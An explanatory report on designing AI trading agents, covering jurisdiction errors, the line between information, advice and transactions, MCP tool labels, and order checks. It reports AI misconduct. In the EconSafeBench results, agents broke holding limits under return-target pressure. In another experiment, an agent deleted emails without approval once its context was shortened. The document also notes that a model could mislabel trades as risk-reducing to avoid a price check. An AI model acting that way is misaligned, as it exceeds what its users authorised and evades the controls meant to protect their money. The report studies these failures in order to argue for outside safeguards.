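In a third test, models reviewed 256 of the orders from the trading sessions and decided whether each was acceptable. The program had rejected half of them. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 of the 128 bad orders when it saw the rules, the account and the order. When it also saw the trader's explanation, it approved 19. Adding an instruction to explicitly check the order reduced this to 2. Claude Fable rejected no good orders in any version. The effect was not clear for the other three models.

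All the wrong approvals concerned cash, holdings or limits on borrowing, and none involved the price limit or the resale rule, so the models had more trouble with the state of the account than with the rules of the market. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash still approved 14.2% of the bad orders after reading that the program had rejected them.

Ding, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Knowledge to Agency*, found a similar gap between wording and substance. They tested 22 models on CNFinBench, which includes a compliance task in which models answer practical cases based on Chinese financial law. Language models graded the answers, and human experts who checked a tenth of the samples largely agreed with the grades. Answers averaged 3.24 for correct use of terms and 2.86 for alignment with policy. Models correctly used terms such as KYC ("know your customer", a firm's checks on who its customers are),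 but they often gave vague goals where the law on money laundering sets specific duties.

The 0.38-point difference is weak evidence, because the graders may be stricter about policy than about vocabulary. The researchers also capped answers at 512 tokens, roughly a page of text, which may have cut off some of the detail they were looking for. Most of the models are also from 2025 or earlier. ReguSim's finding is stronger because it relied on a program instead of graders to check whether an order broke a rule.

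### Wrong limits and wrong countries

General chatbots have the same weakness. In September 2025, the UK consumer group Which? put 40 questions to six AI tools and had its experts mark the answers. One question, "How should I invest my £25k annual ISA allowance?", contained a deliberate mistake, as the allowance is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot didn't correct the figure and gave advice that could lead someone to break the tax authority's rules by paying in too much.

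The tools accepted a false figure from the user. Jurisdiction was not the problem, because the word "ISA" and the researchers' UK internet address made the country clear. An agent should therefore check a limit that the user states, just as it would check a price.

When asked in the same test whether the user needed travel insurance, ChatGPT said it was mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, a group of European countries without border checks between them. That is true only for travellers who need a visa, and UK residents don't need one.

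In *Can AI replace financial advice?*, Rowe interviewed a colleague who had put 15 questions to five chatbots in a separate test by the group. When he didn't say he was in the UK, many answers suited Americans better. On travel insurance for people with existing medical conditions, ChatGPT and Gemini said that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, but UK insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. Someone who relied on the shorter period could fail to declare a condition and later find that the policy doesn't pay. The answers were much better when the colleague specified the UK.

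In another check, Which?'s *Can AI really find you the best savings deal?*, a journalist asked ChatGPT where to put £25,000. ChatGPT used the correct £20,000 limit but quoted an outdated interest rate for one of the accounts it named. The question contained no false limit, so the result doesn't show that ChatGPT would now correct one. The models behind these tools have changed since the 2025 tests, and the error rates will have too.

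The ISA rules will also change in April 2027, when savers under 65 will be able to put only £12,000 a year into cash ISAs, although the overall limit stays at £20,000. An agent that has learned only the £20,000 limit will then give most savers the wrong limit for cash ISAs. It will need the saver's age and the date of the payment as well as the country.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Errors it prevents | Main cost |
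|---|---|---|
| Record the user's country and status | Rules for another country or another kind of customer | Setup questions, and personal data to protect |
| Use dated rule sources | Rules that have ended or not yet begun | Regular upkeep for every country |
| Filter tools by market | Data from the wrong market | Blocks on questions that span markets |
| Decline to answer | Every wrong answer on the topic | Needless refusals |

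**Recording the user's details** is the easiest first step. The agent can ask once for the country where the user pays tax, the type of account and whether the user is a retail customer. It shouldn't infer the country from an internet address, which will be wrong for travellers and can't identify a US citizen living abroad. People move and change status, so the agent should confirm the record before a decision with large tax consequences.

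**A dated rule source** stores each rule with its country, the assets and people it covers, its start and end dates, and the date somebody last checked it. For the wash-sale rule, the entry would list stock and securities, and note the bill that would add crypto-assets. If the last check is too old, the software can withhold the rule, just as it withholds an expired price. The work grows quickly, since five asset classes, four countries and three kinds of customer make 60 combinations, though many share a rule. A developer may do better to support two countries well and state that the agent doesn't cover the rest.

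**Tool filtering** can use labels or a hard block. When Lu and colleagues added their finance labels to the tool descriptions, mismatches fell and a larger share of tool calls succeeded. In one case, an agent without labels made four calls, two of which failed, to answer a question about a Chinese money-market fund. With labels, it chose the right fund tool on its first call. But the labels also made the agent use tools for slightly fewer questions, and it skipped them on some questions that needed them.

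Filtering tools by country needs more care, because a single question can involve more than one country. A UK user who asks about the tax on their Ford shares needs a US share price, an exchange rate and a UK tax rule. A UK-only filter would block the share price, and a US-only filter would leave the agent with the wrong tax rule. The developer should therefore choose data tools by where the investment trades, and tax rules by where the user pays tax.

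**Declining to answer** prevents errors but also withholds many correct answers. Suppose 1,000 people ask the loss question, and an agent that knows nothing about them would apply the wrong country's rule to 50. If the agent always declines, it avoids 50 wrong answers and withholds 950 right ones. Asking each person one short question, where they pay tax, would prevent most of the same errors. People who are refused may also turn to a less careful chatbot. In the Which? survey, about one in six people relied on AI for financial advice.

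A full refusal makes sense when the agent has no current rule for the user's country, or when the law is unsettled, as with some crypto derivatives. In most other cases the agent can give the part of the answer it knows and name the missing fact. For the loss question it could reply: "You can make both trades. Whether the loss counts for tax depends on where you pay tax, what you are selling and which account you use. Which country do you pay tax in?"

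## Separate information, advice and transactions

An agent that explains the wash-sale rule is giving the user information. If it adds that this user should sell their Ford shares before the end of December, it is giving advice, and if it then sells the shares, it has made a transaction. The three kinds of action are:

- An *informational* action reports a fact, such as a price, a holding or a tax rule.
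- An *advisory* action recommends or evaluates something, as in "Ford looks cheap" or "you own too much of it".
- A *transactional* action changes an account or the market, for example by placing or cancelling an order.

FinToolBench uses the same three labels to score whether an agent's tool calls go beyond the user's question. One product can receive all three kinds of request within minutes. The sample prompts in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* include a question about why a share is up today, a request to describe the risks in the user's portfolio and an instruction to buy $100 of a share whenever it falls by 2% in a day.

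### Four borderline cases

If a user asks an agent for US shares that yield more than 4%, the list is information, because the user has chosen the test and the agent only applies it. A request for "good dividend shares for someone like me" requires the agent to choose the test, so that list is advice. An agent that finds 200 matches for the 4% test but shows only the five it ranks highest has also made a selection.

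"Ford's annual volatility is 40%" is a measurement that anyone can repeat. A risk score such as "Ford's risk is 8 out of 10" is an evaluation, because it depends on someone's choice of which factors to count and how much weight to give each. "Ford is too risky for you" is advice to a particular person.

A draft order changes nothing in the market, but it specifies a share, a quantity and perhaps a price. If the user chose all of these, the agent has only filled in a form, but if the agent chose them, the draft is advice that the user can turn into a trade with one tap. Under terms that appear to date from February 2026, Robinhood's Cortex Assistant, which is separate from the company's trading agents, fills in an order ticket based on its interpretation of what the customer wants. The customer must confirm the details before the order goes out.

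A standing instruction to buy Ford if it drops below $12 places no order today, but the user has authorised a future one, so the agent should treat setting it up as a transaction. The user has made the whole decision in advance. An instruction to buy "when it looks cheap" leaves more of the decision to the agent, which has to judge when to trade. Robinhood's "Loops" can be of either type. Roberts reported that a Loop can trade when certain conditions are met or look for opportunities overnight.

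### How the same stale price does different harm

Suppose again that the agent has a Ford price of $12.00 when the real one is $12.50. If it only reports the price, the user has a false belief, which does no harm until they act on it. The user can see the price, so they can correct the error by checking another quote.

Advice tends to leave out the numbers it is based on. Suppose an agent lists shares that cost less than ten times their yearly earnings, and Ford earned $1.22 a share (an invented figure). If the agent uses a price of $12.00 when the correct price is $12.50, a 4% error, it calculates a ratio of 9.8 instead of 10.2 and wrongly includes Ford. The user sees only the company's name. Someone could catch the error only if the agent shows the prices behind its list and their dates.

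Once the agent places an order, only the broker's checks and any limit price still protect the user. After the order executes, the user can reverse it only by trading again at a new price and paying the spread.

A standing instruction can repeat the error with nobody watching. Take the instruction to buy $100 of a share whenever it falls by 2% in a day. Ford closes at $12.80 on Monday and at $12.50 on Tuesday, when the rule correctly buys. On Wednesday the price is $12.52, a rise of 0.2%. But the data service still gives Monday's close as the previous one, so the agent calculates

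(12.52 − 12.80) ÷ 12.80 = −2.2%

and buys again. If it checks every minute and the developer has not limited it to one purchase a day, it could buy 390 times and spend $39,000, or whatever the account holds.

Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing a pre-release version of its agent, allowed automations to run as often as every minute. It warned testers that they might not see quotes they would normally see when placing a trade themselves. Stopping an automation did not cancel orders that Robinhood had already received. The terms for customers may differ, but when any agent runs unattended, the person most likely to notice a strange price isn't watching.

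### Who counts as an adviser in US law

Legal definitions matter to a developer because advice brings duties that plain information doesn't. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, an investment adviser is anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, on the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them, including in writing. The Act excludes the publisher of a genuine newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

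The leading case on that exclusion is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered advisory firm until 1981, when the SEC revoked its registration after he was convicted of misappropriating a client's funds and other offenses. He kept selling newsletters that recommended particular shares. One newsletter had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers. The SEC sued to stop him from publishing but lost the case.

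The Court accepted that Lowe's newsletters fell within the basic definition of an adviser, but it held that the exclusion covered them. It concluded that Congress wanted to regulate people who provide "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns". Every subscriber got the same text, and naming specific shares did not make it personal. The Court also relied on the newsletters being disinterested and not timed to market events. It contrasted them with bulletins that tipsters send in response to market activity, which the exclusion doesn't protect.

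In a footnote, the Court said the SEC had not shown that Lowe had authority over subscribers' money, that subscribers had delegated decisions about their portfolios to him, or that he had dealt with them individually about investments. Lowe had also advertised a telephone hotline. A lower court barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, and he did not contest the ban on a hotline for personalised advice.

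An agent that writes one market summary for all its users looks a lot like Lowe's newsletter. An agent that reads a user's holdings, answers that user's questions and trades in their account has all three features in the footnote. It may also send a warning the moment a share falls, rather than publishing on a regular schedule. These comparisons don't settle whether the publisher exclusion applies, because the footnote describes what was missing from one case, and three of the eight justices who decided it agreed only with the result. An agent's provider also counts as an investment adviser only if someone is paid for the advice. But a developer relying on the exclusion would be safer keeping the output the same for everyone.

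### What counts as a recommendation by a US broker

The Act separately excludes brokers whose advice is solely incidental to their brokerage business and who receive no special compensation for it. When these brokers recommend a trade or an investment strategy to an ordinary customer, another SEC rule, Regulation Best Interest, requires them to act in the customer's best interest.

The rule doesn't define "recommendation". When the SEC adopted the rule in 2019, it told brokers to look at the facts of each case, including whether a customer could reasonably view a message as a "call to action" and whether the message would reasonably influence them to trade a particular security or group of securities. The more closely a broker tailors a message to one customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation.

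In a 2001 notice to brokers, FINRA's predecessor gave examples of online tools that do and don't make recommendations, and these fit language-model agents well. A search tool that lets customers sort shares by their own criteria generally makes no recommendation, but a tool that takes a customer's age, finances and risk tolerance and returns specific securities to buy does make one. Under the notice, several actions that are not recommendations individually can amount to one together, and a broker can't escape its duty by adding a disclaimer.

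### The tests in the EU and the UK

EU law defines investment advice as a *personal recommendation* about one or more transactions in financial instruments. The recommendation has to meet three conditions:

- The firm makes it to someone as an actual or potential investor, or to that person's agent.
- The firm presents it as suitable for that person, or bases it on their circumstances.
- It concerns a step such as buying, selling or holding a particular instrument.

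A recommendation that a firm issues only to the public is not personal. "Ford closed at $12.50" fails the last two conditions. "With your cash balance, you could buy some Ford" meets all three, even if the agent phrases it gently. If the client lets the firm choose the trades, the service is usually portfolio management, which has its own rules. A Loop that looks for opportunities overnight would be close to portfolio management.

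The UK has two tests for regulated advice, and the stricter one applies to firms that the regulator has not authorised. Such a firm gives regulated advice if it advises an investor on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even without considering the investor's circumstances. For most authorised firms, regulated advice means a personal recommendation, much as in the EU. An unauthorised start-up's agent can therefore give regulated advice by saying "Ford is a good buy at this price", while a bank's agent that says the same might not.

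Since April 6, 2026, UK firms have had a third option called *targeted support*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK investment firms, set out the rules in *Supporting consumers’ pensions and investment decisions* (2025). Freshfields' *FCA finalises targeted support rules* explains that a firm with the right permission can make suggestions designed for a group of customers with common characteristics, which places the service between generic guidance and individual advice. The firm must tell the customer that the suggestion is targeted support, according to JD Supra's *UK FCA Near-Final Rules On New Targeted Support For Pensions*.

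For example, a platform might identify customers who have kept most of their savings in cash for years and suggest the same ready-made fund to all of them. An agent could deliver that suggestion. But if a customer replies that they retire next year and asks whether the fund still suits them, a freely written answer is likely to become a personal recommendation. It would be safer for ordinary code to choose from a fixed set of suggestions and for the model only to explain the one chosen. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Rethinking investor engagement*, a law firm's commentary, notes that only seven firms had applied to offer the new service by March 26, 2026, and argues that it blurs a line that used to be clear.

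### Do a broker's agents give advice?

Robinhood does not consider hosting agents to be giving financial advice. According to Roberts, it compares the agents' suggestions and actions to what a customer would get by asking the internet or a friend.

The employee-test agreement gives a fuller version of this argument: a third-party model generates the output, Robinhood neither writes nor endorses it, and the agent carries out a strategy that the customer configures. The argument has some merit. A customer can already ask a general chatbot which shares to buy and type the order into a broker's app, and few people would say the broker had advised them. If hosting an agent brought heavy duties, some customers would go back to doing that, without approvals or spending limits.

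Some members of Congress, by contrast, suspect that brokers could use agents to avoid their duties. In June, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats wrote to the SEC to ask whether a customer's use of a third-party agent relieves a broker of any obligation, including Regulation Best Interest, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They wrote before Robinhood offered its own hosted agents. The case against Robinhood is stronger for those agents, because it supplies the tools and memory around the model as well as the account.

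Regulators have stated principles without ruling on this case:

- **The SEC's chairman.** Paul Atkins, in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, said in May 2026 that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He was speaking for himself, not for the Commission.
- **FINRA.** Its rules are meant to be technology-neutral and continue to apply when brokers use generative AI, according to FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, which creates no new requirements. FINRA also wants brokers to tighten their controls on AI for 2027, as Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reported.
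- **The SEC's staff.** In April 2026 they described when the provider of a crypto trading interface can avoid registering as a broker. It must not route orders, hold users' funds or give recommendations, among other things, according to Mondaq's *SEC staff issues statement on broker dealer registration for crypto user interfaces*. The statement covers only crypto, but if the SEC drew the same line for shares, the developer of an agent that picks shares and sends orders would be in a weak position.

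Lawyers disagree more about who the principles apply to than about the principles themselves. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) concludes that existing rules clearly cover agents used by regulated firms. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, says it is unsettled whether an autonomous agent gives investment advice at all and, if so, whether the adviser is the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool. The lawyers expect that the SEC may settle these questions case by case through enforcement, which could take years. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply to the House letter by August 13, two weeks after the deadline. It also points out that Atkins's principle works when a broker provides its own agent but is much less helpful when the customer connects someone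 else's.

The comparison with a friend seems weak for hosted agents. Friends don't usually charge for what they tell you, but Robinhood planned to charge its standard rate per token for most models. A friend also can't read the customer's account or trade in it. And the agent in the employee test remembered the customer's holdings and past conversations to personalise its behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with giving impersonal information.

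Whether the product gives advice probably depends on the request. When a customer says "Buy $200 of Ford stock", the agent carries out the customer's decision, and Robinhood's description is accurate. When a customer asks for a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, another of the sample prompts, somebody other than the customer has to pick the shares. A customer would reasonably see a human broker's picks as a recommendation, and a developer should plan for regulators to take the same view of an agent's picks, regardless of the disclaimer.

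### How a conversation turns into a trade

Users rarely announce that they now want advice. In this invented conversation, the user has $20,000 in an account, including 560 Ford shares at $12.50, worth $7,000:

| Step | What the user writes | What the agent should do | What the user has authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks how Ford did this week | Report that it fell 6% | Looking up prices |
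| 2 | Asks how much of the account is in Ford | Report 35% | **Change:** reading the account |
| 3 | Asks whether that is a lot | Explain the risk of holding so much of one share | **Change:** an evaluation |
| 4 | Asks what it would take to get down to 10% | Calculate a sale of 400 shares, or $5,000 | The calculation only |
| 5 | "OK, that makes sense" | Offer to prepare an order | No change |
| 6 | Asks the agent to set it up | Fetch a new price and show a draft order | **Change:** a draft, but not yet a sale |

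The agent is most likely to go wrong at step 5. "OK, that makes sense" could mean the user understands the calculation or wants the sale. An agent with a trading tool and an instruction to be helpful may assume the second meaning and sell $5,000 of shares without being asked. Only the user's confirmation of the draft in step 6, which states the share, quantity and price, should authorise the sale.

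Information becomes advice at step 3, though the agent has some choice about how far to go. It could reply that 35% in Ford is too much and the user should sell. It could instead reply that the account would lose 17.5% of its value if Ford's price halved, which lets the user judge whether they hold too much without telling them what to do. A service without permission to give advice should use the second kind of answer.

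The price from step 1 only had to be good enough for a chat, but by step 4 it determines how many shares to sell, so the software should switch to the stricter freshness limit at that point.

**Informational calls can add up to advice.** Suppose the user asks the agent to "look into" their Ford holding. The agent reads the account, fetches volatility figures for Ford and six funds, and looks up the funds' fees. Each call is informational. But the agent then replies with a table that puts a low-fee, low-volatility fund at the top and Ford at the bottom. The user will probably read the table as "sell Ford and buy this fund", even though the agent never writes that, and under the approach in the 2001 notice a regulator could read it the same way.

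A check on each tool call would miss this, because the advice lies in what the agent selected and how it arranged the results. The check has to cover the whole trace and the final reply. A practical test is to repeat the question with another customer's account attached. If the reply now favours a different investment, the agent is tailoring its answer to the customer, a feature common to the US, EU and UK tests. A reply that favours the same fund for everyone may still be a recommendation, so passing this test doesn't prove that the agent gives only information.

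### How to build the separation

An instruction such as "never trade without permission" leaves the decision to the model. It is safer to divide the work so that the part that talks to the user has no means of trading:

| Part | Can read | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Market assistant | Public prices, filings and rules | Nothing |
| Portfolio assistant | The same, plus the user's account | Draft orders only |
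| Order program (ordinary code, no model) | The draft, the approval and a current price | The account, by placing the approved order |

A *credential* is a secret key that a program uses to prove what it is allowed to do. Only the order program should have one that permits trading. The portfolio assistant should have a read-only credential, which many brokers and crypto exchanges offer. Then, if the assistant misreads "OK, that makes sense" as approval to sell, the broker will reject the order.

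A Robinhood vice president told The Information that some customers with agent accounts appear to use them mainly for research. Agents that can't place trades would suit those customers better, since they now risk an unwanted trade to keep a trading ability they hardly use.

A read-only credential doesn't stop an agent from giving advice, because advice is text, and the account data it exposes can make that advice more personal. Outside agents that connect to Robinhood can trade in only one dedicated account but can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts. This limits the money at risk from a mistake, but gives the agent detailed information it can use to tailor recommendations. The market assistant in the table can't see the account, so it has less information for tailoring advice, although users may still type in their age and savings.

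Some developers build one tool for both previews and orders, with an argument such as `preview` set to true or false. If the model sets that argument to false by mistake, it places a trade instead of previewing one. With two separate tools, the developer can give the model the preview tool and withhold the order tool.

The software should keep a record of what the user has approved: which stock, whether to buy or sell, the largest amount, and when the approval expires. The user changes this record with a button or form outside the chat, and the model has no tool to edit it. The order program checks each order against the record, so the model can't later use an approval to sell 400 Ford shares to sell 500, or to sell a different stock.

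### What the Model Context Protocol's labels can and can't do

The Model Context Protocol lets a server attach optional labels to its tools. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that doesn't change anything, and `destructiveHint` marks one that may delete or overwrite something instead of only adding to it. The program that runs the agent can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for approval. If a server leaves them out, the program should assume that the tool may make destructive changes.

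As the names suggest, these are hints. The server's developer writes them, and nothing in the protocol stops a tool labelled read-only from placing an order. Under the standard, programs should not rely on the labels unless they trust the server. A wrong label is more likely to be a mistake than a lie. For example, a developer might add an order function to an old tool and forget to update its label.

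Accurate labels can mislead too, because they were designed for software in general. A purchase adds an order and deletes nothing, so a developer could accurately label it non-destructive even though it spends the user's money. Cancelling an order removes something, but it is often the safer action. There is also no label for advice. A tool that returns "strong buy" for a share changes nothing, so it is correctly marked read-only, and a program that automatically approves all read-only tools will approve it.

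The developer of a trading agent should therefore keep a separate list that assigns each tool to one of the three kinds of action, and have a person review it whenever a server changes its tools. The developer can use the servers' labels to spot disagreements with that list. If a server describes a tool as read-only but the list classifies it as transactional, the program should block the tool until someone finds out which is right.

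## Check the data again before an order is sent

If only the order program can trade, it is also the last place to catch a bad figure. By the time a draft order arrives, the price behind it may be many minutes old and the account may have changed. The program should run these checks in order:

| Check | Condition | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch a new quote | The quote is within the freshness limit and the share is trading | Wait, or use a plan set in advance |
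| 2. Confirm the instrument and unit | Security code, exchange and currency match the draft | Stop and report the mismatch |
| 3. Compare with the price behind the decision | The difference is within a set tolerance | Recalculate and show the user a new draft |
| 4. Test size and exposure | The order fits the available cash and every limit | Reject the order |
| 5. Get approval | The user approves this exact draft before it expires | Drop the draft |
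| 6. Send with a price limit | The broker accepts the order | Report the broker's reason |
| 7. Confirm the result | The broker's records show what happened | Look the order up before sending another |

None of these checks needs a language model. The unit check comes before the price comparison because the same price quoted in pence and then in pounds would look like a hundredfold move. Approval can take minutes, while the other checks take a second or two, so the program has to repeat the first four after the user approves. If they all pass again, it can send the order without asking the user again.

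### When the price moves before approval

Suppose the agent gets a quote of $50.00 and drafts a purchase of 200 shares for $10,000. The user approves it twelve minutes later, when the shares cost $51.20. The result depends on how the program handles the order:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Market order | The user pays about $10,240, which is $240 more than the draft showed |
| Limit order at $50.10 | The order doesn't fill |
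| Tolerance of 0.5% | The price has moved 2.4%, so the program asks for a new approval |

The limit order protects the user's money, but the user may believe they own the shares when the order hasn't filled. If the order stays open, it may also fill hours later, after bad news. The tolerance check requires the user to make another decision, but lets them see the correct price when they make it.

The two methods work best together. If the user approves again at $51.20, the program can send the order with a limit of $51.30, so a further rise can add at most $20 to the cost. The new draft must also keep whatever the user originally fixed, either 200 shares, which now cost $10,240, or a budget of $10,000, which now buys 195 shares.

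A limit on a purchase protects only against a rise in price. If the price had dropped to $45.00 during those twelve minutes, the order with a limit of $50.10 would have filled at once. A 10% fall usually means there is news, and the user might no longer want the shares even at the lower price, so the tolerance should apply in both directions.

The right tolerance depends on how long approvals take. For a share with 40% annual volatility, the typical change over twelve minutes is 0.44%, so a 0.5% tolerance would send back about a quarter of all orders. Over two minutes, the typical change is 0.18%, and the same tolerance would send back fewer than one order in 100. A short expiry on drafts saves users from repeated approval requests if they are available to answer the first one. The 2.4% move in the example is more than five times the typical change, so something has probably happened to the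 company or the market.

### Enforce size limits outside the model

*Exposure* is how much of an account depends on one investment. A user might limit any one stock to 20% of the account. To test that limit, the program needs the current price, holdings and account value. If the account in the example is worth $50,000, 200 shares at $50.00 make up exactly 20% of it. At $51.20 they make up 20.5%, so a program that reused the old price would approve an order that breaks the limit. The test also needs to include open orders, because two orders for 150 shares each would pass separately but take the holding to about 31% if both filled.

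The program should apply such limits even if the model can already state them. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) introduced EconSafeBench, a test of whether agents follow economic rules while pursuing a goal. In each of its 828 cases, a model takes on a role, such as portfolio manager or recruiter, and acts through tools. The rules include limits on holdings, minimum wages and the duty to disclose fees.

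The researchers varied the source of the pressure to break a rule. In some cases the model had only a performance target. In others the user asked for the violation, or another character, such as a manager, pushed for it. The eight models broke a rule in between 8.5% and 40.6% of their actions, with GLM-5 the lowest and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, the highest.

The results for the limit on a single holding were the strangest:

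| Model | Return target only | User asks for the violation | Another character pushes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 6% | 0% | 42% |
| o3-mini | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% | 0% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Max | 19% | 0% | 17% |
| GLM-5 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 0% | 81% |

A developer who tested these models only by asking them to break the limit would have given all eight a perfect score. Perhaps a model given only a return target focuses on the return and pays less attention to the rule than one openly asked to break it. This pattern doesn't hold for every rule. With only a cost target, o3-mini set an illegal wage in 3% of its actions, but it did so every time the user asked. Developers therefore need to test models both with open requests to break a rule and with only a target to meet.

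Choosing one of the better models isn't enough either. In a longer test, Ling and colleagues ran a portfolio agent for 30 periods and raised its return target every ten periods. All eight models kept to the limit for the first ten periods. Once no permitted trade could meet the target, the average violation rate rose to 87.5%. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, which had almost never broken the limit when making single decisions, broke it in 100% and 90% of their actions. When the target stayed at its original level, no model broke the limit.

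The test's impossible target is a fair objection, but users set impossible targets too, and an agent told to make 10% a month may face the same choice every day. The single-decision rates for this limit rest on only about 16 cases per column, each run three times, and newer models may do better. These caveats do little to weaken the case for an outside limit, because the researchers scored the test with a program that read the size of each trade from the tool call and compared it with the limit. If the same program had run before each trade, it could have blocked every one of these violations.

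The program must take the holdings from the broker, since figures supplied by the model may be wrong. It should also store the limits outside the conversation, because software often shortens an agent's context when it gets too long, and instructions can be lost. In one experiment, an agent had to wait for confirmation before deleting any emails. It never deleted any without approval before its context was shortened, but it did so in 30 of 100 sessions afterward.

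A program outside the model can enforce a numeric limit, but it can't easily check whether a client report leaves out a fee. Rules like the one against omitting fees still depend on the model or a human reviewer.

### Confirm the result before trying again

Earlier examples involved tool calls that reported success and returned a bad figure, but a call can also report an error when the order went through. Suppose the program sends the order for 200 shares and the connection drops before the broker replies. The call reports an error, but the broker may already have bought the shares. If the agent tries again, the user could end up with 400 shares and a bill of $20,480.

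The program should give every order its own identifier and look up that identifier before sending another order. Many brokers also reject a second order with the same identifier. If the broker has filled only 120 of the 200 shares, the program should deal with the remaining 80 rather than resend the full order. It should also check cancelled orders, because an order may fill before the cancellation arrives. Afterwards, the program should fetch the holdings from the broker rather than assume what they are.

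In February 2026 an experimental crypto agent made an expensive mistake about its own holdings. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given the agent, Lobstar Wilde, a wallet with $50,000 of the cryptocurrency SOL and told it to turn this into $1 million. Strangers created a token named after the agent and gave its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent began sending small amounts of the token to people who asked for help. On February 22, a user asked for 4 SOL, worth roughly $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus, and the agent sent its entire holding of the token, 52.4 million in all.

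ForkLog reported that the agent put the loss at "a quarter million dollars", while HodlFM, another crypto news site, gave a market value of about $441,788. Both figures overstate what the tokens would have fetched in a quick sale, since the recipient sold them within about fifteen minutes for around $40,000.

Pash later published an explanation, which SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* summarises. An error had crashed the agent's session before the software could save its recent memory. After the restart, the agent still had its notes and personality files, but it had lost the information that it already owned a large stock of tokens. It bought a small amount to give away and checked its balance, which was 52 million tokens. It treated the whole balance as the new purchase and sent all of it.

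By this account, the agent made the transfer because it had a false belief about its holdings, but the balance it fetched was correct and up to date. Checking the balance again would have returned the same number. The agent needed the difference between the balances before and after the purchase, but it used the total.

Gadget Review's *Epic Crypto Fail* instead attributes the payment to a decimal error that turned 52,439 tokens into 52.4 million, and quotes Pash as "still not sure why this happened". He may have said that before investigating. For the decimal theory to be right, the intended gift multiplied by 1,000 would also have to happen to equal the agent's entire holding. Pash's explanation is more convincing, although it is one developer's account of his own software. Either way, a limit of $500 per transfer, enforced outside the model, would have stopped the payment.

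### When there is no fresh price

A data service can fail just as the agent is about to trade. If the order would add risk, as an ordinary share purchase does, the program should wait and tell the user why. The user may miss a good price but keeps their cash.

Refusing to send an order is harder to justify when the order would reduce risk. Suppose a user owns 1,000 shares, bought partly with borrowed money, and has told the agent to sell half of them if the price falls below $48. The agent receives a quote of $47.80 and then the feed stops. If the agent does nothing and the price falls to $44.00, the 500 shares it should have sold lose another $1,900. The price might have risen instead, so waiting doesn't necessarily lose money on average. But the user wanted less risk, and after a large fall the broker may sell the shares at whatever price it can get to recover its loan.

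Developers have several ways to prepare for this:

- **A second data source.** This helps only if it doesn't get its prices from the feed that failed.
- **A wide price limit.** The program could offer the 500 shares with a limit of $45.41, which is 5% below the last quote. If buyers are still paying $47.50, the order should fill near that price, because the limit is only the worst price the user will accept.
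- **A stop order.** This tells the broker in advance to sell once the price reaches a set level, so it works even when the agent's feed is down. It normally becomes a market order at that point, and after bad overnight news the sale may happen far below the chosen level.
- **Cancelling open purchases.** This needs no price at all.

During a trading halt, the agent can't sell on that market whatever data it has, so it should alert the user.

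The user should decide beforehand which orders may go ahead without a fresh price, and ordinary code should check that each order qualifies. Otherwise, a model with a target to meet could avoid the price check by describing almost any trade as reducing risk. The code also needs current holdings. Suppose the agent plans to halve a 1,000-share position by selling 500 shares. If the user has already sold 500 by hand, the agent's order would sell all the remaining shares.

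### How Robinhood's agents work

Robinhood (2026) released a test version of its agent trading on May 27, 2026. Customers could connect an outside agent through the Model Context Protocol and have it trade only shares. The agent could trade only with money the customer put in a separate account. Customers received a notification of every trade and could disconnect the agent at any time. Robinhood promised previews of orders only "when appropriate". It also launched a credit card for agents that day. The spending limit and manual approvals in the announcement apply only to the card.

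On September 29, Robinhood (2026) announced agents built into its own app. The customer names the agent, opens a separate account for it and chooses a model. Roberts reported that all Robinhood customers would have access that week, but the company's announcement described the agents as "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers".

By then more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for outside agents, and agents were using Robinhood's tools almost 30 million times a day, or up to 200 times per account. The company's figure counts all tool use, including price lookups, although Roberts described it as agents "transacting". The purchase of Ford shares in the first section took five tool calls, only one of which placed an order, so agents probably make far fewer trades than tool calls.

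Robinhood asks the customer to approve each trade by a built-in agent unless the customer turns this setting off. Finder, a comparison website, reported that approvals were still rolling out for outside agents. Customers without the setting can tell their agent to ask before trading, but they rely on the model to follow that instruction.

Roberts reported that customers can also limit how much an agent trades at a time. A limit on each trade doesn't cap the total, since an agent could make the same $100 purchase hundreds of times. The balance of the separate account is a firmer limit, as long as the account can't borrow. The terms for Robinhood's employee test allowed borrowing and warned that losses could exceed the initial investment.

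Robinhood's September launch did not include Loops, its standing instructions, and the company still listed them as "coming soon" at the end of October. Customers could already give such instructions to outside agents. Robinhood's own examples for those agents include buying a share each time the price falls 2% in a day.

The tools Robinhood provides for outside agents, which the Ford example used, cover much of this sequence of checks. In the employee test, the tool that checks whether a share can be traded also showed whether trading was halted. But none of the tools compares the new quote with the price the agent used to make its decision, and the help page doesn't explain what the simulated order's warnings cover. Customers who connect their own agent should add that price comparison.

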